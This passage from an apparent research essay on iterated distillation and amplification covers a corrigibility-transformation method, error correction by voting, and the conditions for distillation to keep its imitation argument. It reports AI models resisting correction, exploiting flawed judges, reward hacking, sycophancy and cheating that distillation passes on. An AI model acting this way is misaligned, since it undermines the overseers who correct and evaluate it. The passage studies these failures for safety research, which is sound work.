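*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes building corrigibility into a model's goal instead of relying on the model to learn it by imitation. The method turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version using predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. According to the abstract, this doesn't reduce performance. The method would suit approval-based distillation better than imitation, because a pure imitator has no explicit reward to transform. Resistance to correction, the problem it addresses, is only one way for the induction to fail, and a model that accepts updates can still learn to exploit a flawed judge.

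### Experiments on parts of the loop

Early experiments on IDA were small. When Christiano and Amodei announced OpenAI's work on it, they described the results as preliminary and expected only later versions to include human feedback. The experiments used simple algorithmic tasks that did not involve anyone's conduct.

More recent work tests parts of the loop, usually without a person involved. Africa and Mani trained faulty models on the models' own revised drafts, a very simple form of amplification. Reward hacking fell but sycophancy rose. This happened after only one round with no success filter, though the experiment can't show which of the two conditions failed. The models were also faulty from the start, so it didn't test whether amplification preserves good behaviour.

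In the *Honesty to Subterfuge* experiments, by contrast, the added help clearly increased cheating. In IDA terms, the larger system was a model that could reflect on its score and try again. Distillation passed some of the cheating on to the model alone.

The outlook is better for random errors. An online note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, describes a system called MAKER, in which voting across independent samples from a language model led to zero errors over a million steps. An important condition is that MAKER relied on deterministic checks. When language models do the checking, each check has to accept good answers more often than bad ones, and the checks have to make different mistakes. According to the note, the second requirement is harder to meet, as the calculation with shared faults also suggests.

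### When distillation keeps the imitation argument

For the argument about imitating humans to carry over to a distilled model, a developer would have to meet several conditions:

- The training data contain whatever the team answers, including its failures, refusals and requests for help.
- H solves problems by dividing them up, and doesn't generate many candidates and keep the most appealing one.
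- The new model is capable enough to match the team's answers. Where it isn't, the team gives simpler answers or says that it doesn't know.
- Each round adds very few faults, and the copies that check one another don't share them.
- Someone tests how the whole team behaves, since good imitation is no evidence about that.

Rejection-sampling pipelines break the first condition by design. Training on unselected attempts would meet it, but *daVinci-Agency* found that this can give a much weaker model. IDA is supposed to make up for that loss by having H divide the work well enough that the team's ordinary answers are worth copying. If it can't, a developer will be tempted to keep only the successes, in which case the new model would learn from the filter as well as from H.
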